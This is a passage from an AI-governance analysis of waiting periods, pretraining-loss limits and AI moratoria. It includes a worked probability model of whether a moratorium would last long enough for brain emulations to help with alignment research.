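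A waiting period could also improve the ratio directly. Anthropic's rule restricts only capabilities research, so each new model could be used for alignment research during its first 14 days, though the gain would be limited to the small difference between the new model and the old one. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a stricter version. A developer would register each saved version of a model with an auditor and could then use it only for safety testing until the wait was over. Training could continue during the wait, because stopping it would let unused algorithmic improvements pile up.

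The same problem affects limits on pretraining. In November OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki suggested that companies agree on common limits, based partly on pretraining loss, and cross each one only after reaching a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support the idea in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, but expect companies to keep discovering better algorithms under the limit. A company that broke the agreement could then catch up very quickly. Later stages of training might also be enough to produce a superhuman AI researcher. And companies could game the measure. For example, a model trained never to write the letter Z might be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite on any text containing that letter.

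### How much would a moratorium help?

A moratorium would stop the development of more capable AI for a time. The 2026 memo on whole brain emulation considers whether this could leave enough time to develop emulations, and how much difference having them slightly sooner would make.

Suppose that a moratorium has the same small probability *h* of collapsing in any month, and that emulations take *T* months to build. The probability that it lasts *T* months is about e<sup>−*hT*</sup>. Having emulations Δ months earlier matters only if the moratorium would have collapsed during those Δ months, which has a probability of roughly

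*h*Δ × e<sup>−*hT*</sup>.

This probability is greatest when *h* = 1/*T*, that is, when the average moratorium lasts exactly as long as the emulations take to build. It then equals Δ/(e*T*). The memo sets *T* at 12 months and Δ at 0.3 months, the nine days that $100 million of early funding might save. The result is 0.3/(2.718 × 12), or about 0.9%.

| Average length of the moratorium | Chance that it lasts 12 months | Chance that having emulations nine days earlier makes the difference |
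|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2% | 0.2% |
| 12 months | 37% | 0.9% |
| 5 years | 82% | 0.4% |
| 20 years | 95% | 0.1% |

A very fragile moratorium collapses before the emulations are ready in either case, and a very durable one gives them plenty of time. The memo therefore uses 0.3% as a more realistic figure than the maximum. It combines this with two guesses, a 1% chance that the world agrees on a moratorium and emulations would be useful during it, and a ten-percentage-point reduction in existential risk from having them in time. Multiplying the three figures gives an estimate that $100 million would reduce the risk by about three in a million.

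The calculation assumes a constant risk of collapse, but a moratorium might become stronger as governments learned to enforce it, or weaker as better algorithms made secret projects cheaper. It also assumes that emulations take a known time to build and are useful as soon as they exist. An emulated researcher would still need months or years to do the alignment research, and the moratorium would have to last through that time.

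The result is small mainly because nine days is a short time. With the same assumptions, cutting the building time from 12 months to six could raise the chance of having emulations in time by up to 25 percentage points. Doubling the moratorium's average length from one year to two would help about as much, raising its chance of lasting 12 months from 37% to 61%. Someone who wants emulations to help with alignment should therefore probably care much more about the moratorium than about small grants for brain research, which might also help AI developers.

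Human enhancement needs a much longer moratorium, because the enhanced children would take decades to grow up. A moratorium with a 5% chance of collapsing each year would have only a 21% chance of lasting 30 years. Automated researchers could use even a short moratorium, since they already exist. But Carlsmith points out that it would have to allow alignment research while preventing capabilities research. Because the same agents and chips can do both, inspectors would need to know what the agents were working on.
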